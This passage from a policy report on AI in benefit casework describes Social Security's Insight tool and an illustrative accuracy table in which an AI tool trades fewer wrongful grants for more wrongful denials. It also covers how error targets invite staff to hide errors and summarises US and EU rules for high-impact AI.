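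A Social Security lawyer proposed Insight in 2015. The agency offered it to some appeals staff to use voluntarily in early 2017 and found that it did not slow their work. Most survey respondents found its alerts accurate. All appeals staff had it by late 2017, and hearing offices had it by late 2018.

The agency's own studies associate Insight with better decisions and more efficient work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that few formal evaluations have measured its effect on accuracy or on how many cases come back for a new decision. The lawyer who created Insight is one of the paper's four authors, and another held a senior post in the appeals office. Staff who volunteered for the pilot may also have been more careful or keener on technology than their colleagues.

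The appeals office freed up staff for projects like Insight by becoming faster. It set numerical targets and shortened training, and output rose from 94 cases per staff member in fiscal 2009 to 161 in 2017. It then moved about 6% of its staff to data analysis and other exploratory work. This is an unusual case of an agency using some of the time it saved to look for errors.

Like any review of the file, Insight can't find a medical record that nobody requested. Its alert count would also make a poor accuracy target, because staff can clear every alert before a decision goes out, and the count would then fall to zero even if other kinds of error were increasing.

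### A one-page report

Managers are more likely to notice a loss of accuracy if it appears on the same page as the time saved. Here is a year's report for the invented agency, which sent 5% of its 200,000 claims to the group without AI. Reviewers checked 2,400 decisions from each group.

| Year to September | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes per decision | 37 | 48 | 11 fewer |
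| Median days from claim to decision | 26 | 29 | 3 fewer |
| Wrongful denials, as a share of decisions | 7% | 5% | up 2 points (0.7 to 3.3) |
| Wrongful grants, as a share of decisions | 3% | 5% | down 2 points (0.9 to 3.1) |
| Refusals that claimants appealed | 14% | 14% | none (1 point either way) |
| Decided appeals that claimants won | 38% | 31% | up 7 points (3 to 11) |

The tool has led to fewer wrongful grants but more wrongful denials, and about 3,800 more people a year are going without money they are owed. The appeals figures support this. The overall error rate is 10% in both groups, so a report that gave only that figure and the time saved would make the tool look like a success.

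A note under the table should state who drew the sample, how many reviews could not be finished, how many files held too little evidence to judge, and whether any definition has changed. If the note left out a changed definition, readers could mistake a relabelling like the Home Office's for an improvement. If each review takes an hour, the 4,800 reviews would take about three people working full time.

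Setting a target for these error rates gives people a reason to hide errors. An agency can reduce that incentive by judging reviewers on how well their scores match a second, blind review, and never on how few errors they find. An auditor can also plant known errors among the cases reviewers receive. Caseworkers shouldn't have individual error targets, because checking 50 of a caseworker's cases leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

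The most useful target for managers links speed to accuracy. The agency could allow a higher daily quota only while the upper end of the confidence interval for extra wrongful denials stays below a preset limit. In the table, the upper end is 3.3 points, so a two-point limit would block the increase. Where money depends on the error rate, the amount should rise gradually, not in steps as it does under the new SNAP law.

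### What the rules require

OMB, the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI under a 2025 memo, M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI used as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims is high-impact, and a tool can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

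For these uses, agencies must test the tool under realistic conditions before launch. They must also write an impact assessment, get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool, and schedule reassessments after significant modifications. After launch, they must monitor for changes in the tool or in how staff use it. People affected by decisions must have access to a human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to document all this and must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

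The memo leaves large gaps for casework. An agency could argue that an AI summary or a draft question is not a "principal basis" for the decision, which would exempt many tools caseworkers use from these rules. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memo doesn't require a random sample, a comparison group or a published error rate, and it doesn't bind the state agencies that decide unemployment and SNAP claims.

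The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum claims. The duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The Act also requires suppliers to monitor these systems after sale. But a system that only does preparatory work for an assessment can fall outside the high-risk category, so suppliers of summary tools may make much the same argument as in the United States.

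Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include most casework tools, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

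The Administrative Conference of the United States addresses decision quality more directly in its 2021 recommendation on quality assurance. According to Glaze and colleagues, two of whom advised on the recommendation, the Conference recommends that agencies use data analysis and machine learning to check decisions, in addition to the peer review and random sampling described in section four. Agencies are not required to follow the recommendation.
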